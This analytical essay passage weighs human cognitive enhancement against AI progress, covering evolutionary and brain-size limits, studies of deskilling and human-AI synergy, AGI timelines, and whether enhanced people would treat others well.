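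The remaining answer is that evolution could not have made the change, or has not had time. It cannot build silicon chips, and it cannot reach a design if every intermediate step is harmful. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix. Removing it might help, but a smaller one is more likely to become infected, so evolution may be unable to remove it gradually. Evolution is also slow. They calculate that a gene variant that raises reproductive success by 0.1% takes about 230,000 years to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population.

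Slow selection could well explain why the helpful variants behind polygenic scores haven't already spread. In the earlier example with 10,000 variants, one copy added about 0.12 IQ points. If 15 points once raised reproductive success by 10%, which is a generous assumption, one copy would have raised it by 0.08%. The variant would then have taken nearly 290,000 years to spread that far, about as long as our species has existed. Many helpful variants could therefore still be uncommon without having any hidden drawback. Slowness is a much weaker explanation for a drug that acts on one well-known receptor, because evolution could easily have adjusted that receptor.

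### Trade-offs inside the mind

Some drawbacks of greater ability arise within thinking itself. A person working on a problem must decide when to switch approaches. Suppose that t minutes on an approach produce a benefit of 1 − e^(−0.1t), so that each extra minute adds less, and that switching takes 5 minutes. The benefit per minute is highest if the person switches after about 9 minutes. Someone who spends 20 minutes on each approach gets about 18% less benefit per minute. A drug that lengthens concentration would therefore help people who give up too soon and hinder those who already switch at the right time. This may partly explain why stimulants help weak performers more than strong ones.

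Improving one ability can also damage another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, a man whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevsky had trouble recognising faces because he remembered each change of expression and could not pick out what stayed the same.

If two abilities compete for a limited resource and each has diminishing returns, moving away from the best balance loses more performance than it gains. For example, suppose performance on each ability is the square root of the resource it receives. Splitting 100 units equally gives each ability a score of 7.07. Moving 10 units from one to the other raises the favoured score by 0.67 but lowers the other by 0.75.

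This is a reason for caution about large changes, but it does not prove that they must fail. Evolution balanced our abilities for survival in the past, and a modern researcher might gladly give up some alertness to predators for better concentration. People who are good at one cognitive task also tend to be good at others, which suggests that many improvements within the ordinary range do not weaken other abilities. Trade-offs are more likely beyond that range, where a self-reinforcing loop of enhancement would have to go.

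### Size, energy and speed

The brain also has physical limits. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 when they pooled the evidence in 2015. The standard deviation of brain volume is about 10% of the average. If a larger brain directly causes higher intelligence, a brain 10% larger would add 6 IQ points on the higher correlation and 3.6 on the lower. Gaining 30 points from size alone would then require a brain 50% to 83% larger, if the relationship held that far outside the normal range.

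Energy would not prevent this. If the brain's energy use rose in proportion to its volume, the larger of those brains would raise a person's total energy use by about 17%, or roughly 400 kilocalories a day. Birth is a greater problem, because a brain 83% larger in volume is about 22% wider, and a newborn's head enlarged to match would probably not fit through the birth canal. The baby could be born by caesarean section, or the extra growth could happen after birth, but that might lengthen childhood and so increase the delay in the loop.

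Larger brains are also slower to coordinate. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels about two million times as fast. Signals take 22% longer to cross a brain that is 22% wider, unless the nerve fibres become thicker, and thicker fibres take up more space. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found in 2000 that mammals with twice as much grey matter, which contains most of the brain's nerve cells, have about 2.3 times as much white matter, the wiring that connects those cells.

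These limits don't rule out one large improvement over today's brains, or perhaps several, but they make each further increase in size harder than the last. No gene or drug could make nerve signals travel a thousand times faster. A working brain emulation could avoid all three limits. Running at a hundred times normal speed, it could do 25 years of learning in three months, but the loop would then depend on computer engineering rather than human biology.

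## AI systems as amplifier and as rival

AI assistants are the only form of cognitive enhancement that already reaches a large part of humanity. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, or about one person in seven. Using an assistant requires no clinic visit or surgery, and companies release better models every few months. But AI may overtake people before any strongly enhanced child has grown up, in which case enhanced humans would have little part in starting a singularity.

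### What people achieve with AI

Some of the best evidence comes from software companies, which keep records of everything their programmers produce. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for colleagues to check.

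He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI. They also tracked developers whose AI use had not changed, to account for company-wide trends. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. Output per engineer did not come close to doubling until April 2026, ten months after the announcement, and under the strictest statistical controls the gain from AI was about 50%. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

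The number of pull requests is a rough measure of useful work, and developers chose when to start. The company also did not limit AI spending, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry. They cite an earlier field study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. Still, the share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so the extra code was not obviously worse.

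The developers' role changed as output grew. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer had twice as many to check, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

### What they can do without it

He and colleagues did not test how well the developers could program without AI. Several other studies have tested unaided performance, mostly in education and medicine.

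*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice than students without GPT-4, but 17% worse in an exam where nobody could use it. The paper adds evidence from millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, where generative AI reduced the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. This evidence is observational and comes from comparing problems that students could easily hand to an AI with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

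*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. Some of the 354 participants could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12 fraction problems, but everyone had to solve the last three alone. Those who had lost the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group. Part of this gap was probably an artefact, because the study excluded people who failed the early problems, and weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers.

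They corrected this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the AI was available. Among the 585 people whose results they kept, the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the control group 77%. The gap was largest for people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers, who solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so these differences may partly reflect the people themselves. The control group had also practised more, so some of the gap is learning that the AI group missed rather than ability they lost.

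*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a milder result from a board game. AI improved play while it was available, but when people later played without it, those who had used it held only 0.25 more discs per game than those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who played best with the AI tended to play worst without it, but the people who had used it still rated their unaided performance more highly than the control group rated theirs.

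For professionals, the fear is that AI will erode skills they already have. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

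A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. Seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but almost all of this gain over the first phase disappeared when the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did only a few examinations in the last phase.

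The Norwegian figures make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, though a smaller loss is possible. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using the AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The two teams also counted different kinds of growth.

After using AI, people in these studies performed about as well as before, or somewhat worse, when they worked without it. Genes and drugs are judged by their effect on unaided ability, and by that standard AI assistants have not yet enhanced anyone much. But the gains in what people can do while using AI are already larger than those from any drug.

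### When the person adds nothing

The second measure has a problem, because an AI that could do the whole task would make anyone look enhanced. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of research on chess, deal with this by separating two quantities. Let P(H) be the performance of the human alone, P(A) that of the AI alone, and P(H + A) that of the two together. Then

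augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI 85%, and the doctor with the AI 80%. The AI improves the doctor's accuracy by 10 percentage points (the augmentation), but the two together are still 5 points less accurate than the AI alone (a synergy of −5 points).

This is the usual pattern in experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, covers 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, more than twice the overall effect of any stimulant in the trials that Roberts and colleagues pooled. But in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

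*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that working together helped more when the person was initially better than the AI. When the AI was better, the person's involvement often made the results worse. People accept bad advice because it looks authoritative, reject good advice because they do not understand it, and stop paying attention after a long run of correct answers. Some of this may be fixable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same data and suggests that people contribute more when they find out whether their decisions were right and when the AI explains its advice.

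Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that are better than they are. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess that let each player consult a chess program. The program was to calculate tactics while the human planned. "Freestyle" tournaments later allowed any combination of people and computers, known as centaurs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398, used three computers to win one of these events against teams of strong grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method for using several programs could make up for weaker chess skills.

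According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), centaurs (teams of humans and programs) outperformed the best programs in tournaments from 2005 to 2008, even though those programs were already stronger than any person. Players said they had learned where their own judgement was better than the machine's.

That advantage depended on weaknesses in the programs that later versions no longer had. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues, who found that chess skill predicted results less well once strong programs were involved, and that skill at choosing and tuning the programs mattered more. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, the former world champion Jon Edwards writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that powerful new programs based on neural networks have changed everything. A contributor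 to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no wins in the world championship that began in 2022. If this unverified count is right, no finalist's judgement was good enough to win a game, though perfect play may lead to a draw anyway.

Managing the machines may not remain a human job either. Shoresh combined a chess program that imitates human moves with a much stronger one, and found that the pair could in principle beat either program alone if something chose well between their moves. A neural network trained to make that choice did it better than a chess expert.

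Ciancarini and Pareschi conclude that the boundary between useful and useless human involvement moves as machines improve. Once an AI is far ahead at a particular decision, a person who intervenes is more likely to worsen its choice than improve it. They also describe an exception to AI's poor record on unaided human ability. Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself to play, and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then did better on their own. This was enhancement in the strict sense, but it involved only four people and one game.

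Chess also has a fixed goal, unlike most work. A person who adds nothing to the quality of a decision may still decide what the work is for, and humans would have to keep doing that to steer a singularity. But choosing goals well requires understanding the results. The reviewers in He and colleagues' study could still reject the AI's code, though that power matters less if people approve most of it without comment.

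### AGI forecasts and an enhanced child's age

AI has improved very quickly. METR, a research group, measures the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) show a rise from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), but warned that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive still differ by more than a decade.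 In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, but it uses a more demanding definition and assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute has also said that the median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially.

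An enhanced child needs roughly 15 to 25 years to grow up and begin contributing. The table shows how old two such children would be at each date.

| Forecast | AGI arrives | Child born in 2027 | Child born in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2032 | 5 | not yet born |
| Superforecasters | 2047 | 20 | 11 |
| Experts | 2050 | 23 | 14 |

The child born in 2027 could have had only embryo selection, which adds a few points. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong germline methods technically possible within 5 to 10 years. The child born in 2036 represents the slow end of that guess. Another commenter expects it to take about 50 years, because doctors would first want to see a slightly modified generation reach adulthood, but calls this a wild guess.

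Even if AGI arrived on the experts' median date, the first strongly enhanced people would only be in their early teens. By that forecast, AGI is as likely to come later as earlier, so they might still grow up in time. But a plan that relies on them depends on AGI arriving late or being delayed.

### Halting AI and enhancing people first

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they propose delaying it through a worldwide halt. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals that people intend. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect today's researchers to solve it on the first attempt, and they think a failed first attempt would be fatal.

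*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal for collaborators that accompanies the book, argues that more intelligent researchers might notice their own blind spots and develop a theory of intelligence good enough to get alignment right the first time. It starts from people because they already share basic motives and so are, in its words, "pre-aligned". If alignment proved too hard even for enhanced researchers, they might still design better treaties and institutions. They might also speed up medicine and other sciences so much that there would be less reason to risk building superhuman AI.

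The appeal calls the necessary gain modest but describes it as "one or two steps beyond Einstein", which is well outside the range in which anyone has tested a polygenic score. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that success would be easy or guaranteed.

A strong germline method would take ten years to develop and the children another 20 to 25 to grow up, so the halt would also have to last 30 to 35 years before they could begin research. If a halt has the same chance p of failing each year, the chance that it lasts 30 years is (1 − p)³⁰, which is 74% if p is 1%, 21% if p is 5% and 4% if p is 10%.

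Some kinds of AI research are also easier to stop than others. Benson-Tilsen points out that large training runs need data centres, chips and electricity, all of which governments can detect. But people can do theoretical work on ordinary computers, and it is hard even to define which theories count as AI research. Over several decades, such work could reduce the computing power AGI requires, which would steadily weaken a halt based on controlling data centres.

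Another objection, from a commenter on *New cause area*, is that we should build a safe, aligned AI first and use it to develop enhancement much faster than people could. If unenhanced researchers can align such an AI, this is clearly the quicker route, and AI would start the singularity, with enhancement as one of its products. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this plan assumes a solution to alignment, the problem they want enhanced people to solve.

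### Why work on it if AGI may come first

Benson-Tilsen accepts that AGI within 15 years would make germline methods almost useless, but he gives several reasons to work on them anyway. He argues that a pause on AI would only delay the problem, and that somebody has to use the delay to prepare a lasting solution. He also says that very few people work on strong enhancement, so one more would make a larger difference there than among the thousands in AI safety. Finally, he doubts that methods for adults would be faster without a very large investment. Each experiment on an adult brain might take months or years, whereas polygenic scores already draw on data from a huge number of living people.

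He supports this with a calculation. Suppose that AGI has the same chance h of arriving each year and would be fatal if it came before enhanced people had made the world safe. Achieving that in year 40 instead of year 50 lowers the risk by

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

If h is 5%, the median date for AGI is a little under 14 years away and the benefit is about 5 percentage points. If h is 10%, the median is a little under 7 years away and the benefit is about 1 point. If the median were 24 years away, close to the experts' forecast, the benefit would be about 8 points.

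Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be enormously valuable. But the formula assumes that enhanced people are certain to succeed. If their chance were one in five, the benefits would fall to about 1 and 0.2 percentage points. The plan also depends heavily on AGI arriving late. If the annual chance of AGI, h, is 5%, the chance of reaching year 40 without it is only 13%, and if h is 10%, the chance is 1.5%.

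Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI could well be that late. He argues that AI systems got most of their abilities by copying what people had already worked out, and that they still learn inefficiently and rarely produce good new concepts. This may be true, but it is his interpretation of current systems, not a measurement. If OpenAI's new mathematical results hold up, they will be evidence against at least part of his argument.

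### Whether enhanced people would lower the risk

Even if enhanced people arrived in time, they might make things worse. Benson-Tilsen wrote two essays on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025) gives his reasons for expecting HIA to help, and the second essay (January 2026) gives reasons it might hurt. He warns that he does not believe many of the arguments in the second essay, although some give him pause.

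Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument in favour is a "reversal test". He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. But someone who thinks AI is the main danger could reject the first step, since less able researchers would build AI more slowly. Benson-Tilsen himself raises an objection to the second step in *part 2*, which is that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them.

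He also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Building a reactor that produces usable power takes more understanding than causing a meltdown. Researchers who want AGI can learn from repeated failures, but those who want it to be safe may get only one attempt at the system that matters. Extra intelligence should therefore help safety researchers more. He expects the most able researchers to see the danger more clearly and make it harder for others to dismiss.

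The opposite case is that extra intelligence could speed up AI development more than regulation or alignment research. Research held back by a lack of difficult ideas, including theoretical work on AGI, would gain a great deal. Regulation might gain much less, because it depends on explaining, negotiating and waiting for people to change their minds. Alignment research could also gain less than work on making AI more capable, which gives quick feedback and allows many people to work in parallel.

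Enhancement would not be enough either if it sped up AGI and alignment research equally. Suppose that AGI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, AGI would arrive in 15 years and the solution in 30, so AGI would still come first.

Benson-Tilsen's remaining worry is that enhancement aimed at IQ would raise ability without raising wisdom. He compares it to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. As evidence, a commenter under *part 2* notes that about 11 million people would have an IQ above 145 if one bell curve described the whole world, and almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. Someone points out in a reply that the number is too high, because test makers set the scale in rich, healthy countries. The observation is weak evidence in any case, since very few people of any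 ability work on any particular problem. The commenter thinks the case for enhancement probably depends on how good people would be at strategy afterwards. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking this through, but expected to conclude that both enhancement and finding ways to influence other traits, for example through good parenting, would be very valuable.

Nearly all these arguments are conjecture. Nobody has compared the effect of a gain in intelligence on alignment research with its effect on other AI research, and Benson-Tilsen labels some of his claims as speculation. One is that unhappy childhoods push some gifted people towards building AGI, which he says might apply to 4% of them or to 40%. He cites the long historical trend towards better health, less war and more freedom as evidence that enhancement would help, though he thinks the trend may be a result of growing wealth.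 But people developed nuclear weapons and AI in the same period.

The most direct evidence on the other side is that many able people already choose to build more capable AI, despite years of public warnings, because the work is interesting and pays well. Enhanced children would grow up with the same incentives unless those incentives changed. Benson-Tilsen replies that changing them is a hard problem that needs more intelligence. But the children could supply that intelligence only once they were old enough to be recruited to build AI. An effective halt would remove many of those jobs before then, so enhancement has a much better chance of lowering the risk if the halt comes first.

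## Whether enhanced people would treat everyone else well

If some people ever become strongly enhanced, how they treat everyone else will largely determine whether unenhanced people stay safe, keep their standing, and retain a share of resources.

### Human motives

The main reason for optimism is that enhanced people would still have human motives, which is why *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* calls humans "pre-aligned". The paper also argues for trusting them over machines because other people can usually follow a human's reasoning and have some chance of telling who is really kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. Upbringing is another reason for optimism, because a child born from a selected or edited embryo would depend on ordinary parents and teachers for years, and would grow attached to them before being able to outwit them.

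These reasons weaken as the gain in ability grows. People could check the arguments of a slightly better researcher, but they might have to take a far better one's conclusions on trust. A clinic could choose kind adults for a brain implant, but it couldn't choose embryos this way, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will become a kind person. If everyone can have enhancement, some cruel people will have it too, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen sets aside the idea of offering it only to good people, which he considers largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

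Michael Anissimov, a futurist who helped organise the Singularity Summit conferences, told Gizmodo (2016) that enhanced people could still have "a merely human-level morality" and use their intellects for hedonistic or even genocidal purposes. People who want to dominate others often fail because the others are able enough to notice and resist, and a large gain in ability could remove that check. Anissimov coined the name "Maximillian" for a leader who uses enhancement to make his position unassailable. He also thought that someone more intelligent than everyone else might become alienated enough to lose all empathy. He therefore expected enhanced humans to be harder to control than a machine properly designed to be benevolent, though Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody knows how to design such a machine.

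Evidence on existing people gives these fears limited support. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* describes the association between psychopathy and intelligence as generally weak. Intelligence does not easily bring power either. John Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 managers in 2017 and found that ratings of their leadership peaked at an IQ of about 120 and fell above that. A Maximillian would need followers, money and weapons as well as ideas. But a ruler who already had those could use enhancement to keep them, which is closer to what Anissimov describes.

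### Generosity and crime

More than 90% of Swedish men born between 1951 and 1979 took an intelligence test at about 18, when they enlisted for military service. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) compared the scores of 1.2 million of these men with official records of what they did later. They also compared the twins in 5,890 pairs with each other to reduce the influence of family background. The table shows how much the probability of each behaviour rose with each additional 15 IQ points.

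| Behaviour | All men | Within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Having an environmentally friendly car | 14% | 13% |

Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) gives almost the same figures for all men in the final version of the study. Family background evidently explains part of the association, especially for voting. Other inherited traits might explain some of the rest, because the pairs included fraternal twins, who differ genetically. The generosity was also modest, since a man counted as a donor if he made one gift of 200 kronor, about $20, in four years.

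Other studies are less encouraging. Elinder and Erixson cite laboratory games in which more intelligent people gave more, others in which they gave less, and a few in which there was no difference. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) asked 662 people about their donations and volunteering and found correlations with IQ of only 0.01 and −0.06. In 2022, Jeromy Anglim and colleagues pooled data on more than 160,000 people. Of the five main personality traits, openness (0.20) and neuroticism (−0.09) had the strongest correlations with intelligence, so the correlation with agreeableness, which covers kindness and trust, must be weaker than 0.09.

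Picking out kind people by their personalities would not be easy either. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled 770 studies of games in which players could help or exploit one another. Correlations between personality traits and helpful behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26, so even the most predictive trait accounted for only about 7% of the variation in that behaviour.

The evidence on crime is more consistent. *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* cites a systematic review in which delinquents' IQs were about half a standard deviation lower than other people's. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) studied 700,514 Swedish men in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* and found that those who scored higher on cognitive tests were less likely to have been convicted of a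 violent crime. The association was about half as strong between full brothers, and test error was too small to explain the whole drop. If the remaining association were entirely causal, a gain of 15 IQ points would lower the share of men with such a conviction from 6.6% to about 4.5%.

Convictions also depend on getting caught. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* found fewer rearrests among young people with higher IQs, but notes that they may simply have been better at avoiding detection.

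### Cooperation when it pays

Intelligence may affect how people treat others even if it does not make them kinder. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) had university students play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12. After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing again. Students who scored higher on a reasoning test played only with each other, as did those who scored lower.

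The two groups cooperated about equally at first. By the end, cooperation had reached 80–90% in the higher-scoring group but was still about 40% in the other. Lower-scoring players were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but lost them more later. In sessions that mixed the two groups, earnings converged, and Proto and colleagues saw no sign that the more intelligent players were exploiting the rest.

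But the higher-scoring players cooperated more when it was likely to earn them more points, not out of kindness. When the chance of another round fell to 50%, the gap between the groups largely disappeared, and cooperation was low in both. To see why, suppose that a player either always defects or cooperates until the partner defects. With a 75% chance of continuing, a pair plays four rounds on average. Against a cooperative partner, cooperating earns 4 × 48 = 192 points and defecting earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. Against a defector, cooperating earns 12 + 3 × 25 = 87 and defecting earns 4 × 25 = 100. Cooperating is the better choice if more than about 16% of partners are cooperative. With a 50% chance of continuing, that threshold rises to about 38%. In a questionnaire afterwards, the higher-scoring players were no more likely than the others to say they had cooperated because it felt right.

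Those players mostly did not know how intelligent their partners were, whereas enhanced people probably would. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) used the same game but showed players their own test score and roughly what their partner had scored. The odds that the higher-scoring player in a pair would open by cooperating fell by more than 75%, which would lower a 60% chance of cooperating to about 27%. Lower-scoring players suffered most, because they more often cooperated while their partner defected. The effect faded as the higher-scoring players learned that defecting lost them points too.

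Lambrecht and colleagues also tried a game in which two players earned nothing unless they agreed on one of two outcomes, one favouring each player. When the outcomes paid 48 points to one player and 25 to the other, higher-scoring players tried to force their preferred outcome. When the payments were 48 and 12, they gave way more often, so knowing that they were more able did not always make them more selfish.

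In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the weaker player's power to defect in return restored cooperation. In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans without any such power, too weak ever to resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought that common humanity would require people to treat them gently, but that rules of justice and property would not apply to them. Unenhanced people in that position might be safe, but they would have no secure share of resources.

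Unenhanced people would probably still have something to trade, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an enhanced person can produce 100 designs or care for 20 patients in a day, while an unenhanced person can produce one design or care for 10 patients. The enhanced person is better at both, but gives up five designs for each patient, while the unenhanced person gives up a tenth of a design. Both gain if the unenhanced person provides the care at any price between those two amounts. However, the price could be close to the bottom of that range, and wealthy enhanced people could still drive up the cost of land and housing.

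### Much larger differences in ability

We can learn little from these studies about people with IQs of 150 or more, because the highest band on the Swedish military test covers everyone above 126 and the players in the games were ordinary university students. *Criminal Genius* (Oleson, 2016), one of the few studies of very high scorers, compares 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 to 756 people who averaged 115.4. The high-IQ group reported committing more crimes but had fewer convictions. The result is weak, because the crimes were self-reported and people with more to report may have been keener to answer, but it is a reason not to assume that crime keeps falling as intelligence rises.

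The players in these games understood one another's choices and could respond to them, which might not be true if the differences between people were much larger. Benson-Tilsen suggests that society would be less able to regulate people unlike any it had dealt with before. Others would find it harder to understand what they were doing, to catch them lying, and to offer them the friendship and support that help people stay attached to others. A large early group of enhanced people would have one another for company, but he warns that they might share the same mistakes and do less to correct them.

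Enhanced people might also differ in character from naturally intelligent people. The first parents to use a controversial method might be unusually willing to break rules, or might want to recruit their children to a cause. Some of those children could become selfish or reckless if other people persecuted them. Benson-Tilsen offers these as possibilities to investigate, and nobody has evidence on how likely they are.

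### Whether morality must keep pace

Even if enhanced people behaved better on average, a few of them might do enormous harm. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made this argument in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008). As science advances, weapons of mass destruction become easier for smaller groups to make. Cognitive enhancement would speed up that advance and help more people use the results. A very small number of malicious people could then endanger everyone.

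The argument depends on how many people are both able and willing to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that only people with an IQ above 145 could make a certain weapon. If everyone gained 15 points, about 17 times as many people could make it. If the share of them willing to use it fell by a third, as violent convictions did in the estimate from Swedish brothers, there would still be more than 11 times as many dangerous people as before. To cancel the increase, that share would have to fall by about 94%.

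Persson and Savulescu accepted that cognitive enhancement also has benefits, and did not claim that this argument settles the case against it. They concluded that research into it must go together with research into moral enhancement, meaning ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They thought drugs or genetic changes could in principle do this, since both dispositions have a biological basis, but that effective methods were probably a long way off. They saw strong reasons to make any safe methods compulsory, because the people who most needed them would be the least likely to volunteer.

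John Harris, a philosopher who supports enhancement, replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that better reasoning is a large part of moral improvement. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs that evidence and argument can correct, and people can feel more sympathy without knowing what would help. He also argued that people need science and innovation to defend themselves against disasters, so slowing them down has dangers too. Finally, he quoted Milton's line that God made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argued that acting well has no virtue if a person could not have acted badly.

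Persson and Savulescu answered that a person with strengthened altruism would be no less free than someone born kind. That seems right for a modest change, since kind people can still choose to do wrong. Harris's objection is stronger against a treatment that makes wrongdoing impossible. Compulsory treatment raises another problem, because a government that could adjust everyone's sense of justice could also make them obedient, which would help someone like Anissimov's Maximillian.

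The Swedish results give Harris some support, because part of the association between intelligence and good conduct may be causal. But the effect is far smaller than the 94% fall the example requires, so his reply relies mainly on enhanced people becoming better at preventing harm.

### Who gets enhancement first

Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point about prevention in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. Human societies usually rely on a moral majority to restrain people who break its rules. If only a few people have a powerful technology, a dangerous minority might capture it, or those who have it might drift from everyone else's standards. If it is widely available, the majority gains the same abilities and can still restrain the minority.

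This works best against harms that a majority can stop or undo. If 10 people try to cause a catastrophe and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If enhancement raised the number of attackers to 115, in line with the earlier example, that chance would rise to 69%. To bring it back to 10%, the enhanced majority would have to cut each attacker's chance to about 0.09%. Wide access would prevent a small elite from dominating everyone else, but it might increase the danger from individuals.

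Access will probably be limited at first because embryo selection with IVF is expensive. Some of the cost should fall. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, reading a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. But IVF requires surgery and skilled staff, which do not become cheaper in the same way. Governments could pay for it, as some already do for infertile couples, but they would first have to accept selection for intelligence.

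A head start would matter much less if other families soon caught up. The worry is that it could compound, because a child inherits the genetic gains that the parents received. If a family selects embryos in every generation and other families never do, its average advantage follows

next advantage = (1 + m)/2 × present advantage + g

Here g is the gain from one round of selection (about 7 IQ points for the best of ten embryos), and m measures how far partners share the advantage. If people pair up at random, m is 0 and each generation loses half the inherited advantage. If enhanced people have children only with one another, m is 1 and their children keep all of it. The table also includes 0.4 because spouses' IQs correlate at about that level.

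| Generation | Random partners (m = 0) | Similar partners (m = 0.4) | Enhanced partners only (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 11.9 | 14 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 15.3 | 21 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 17.7 | 28 |
| Eventual limit | 14 | 23 | no limit in this formula |

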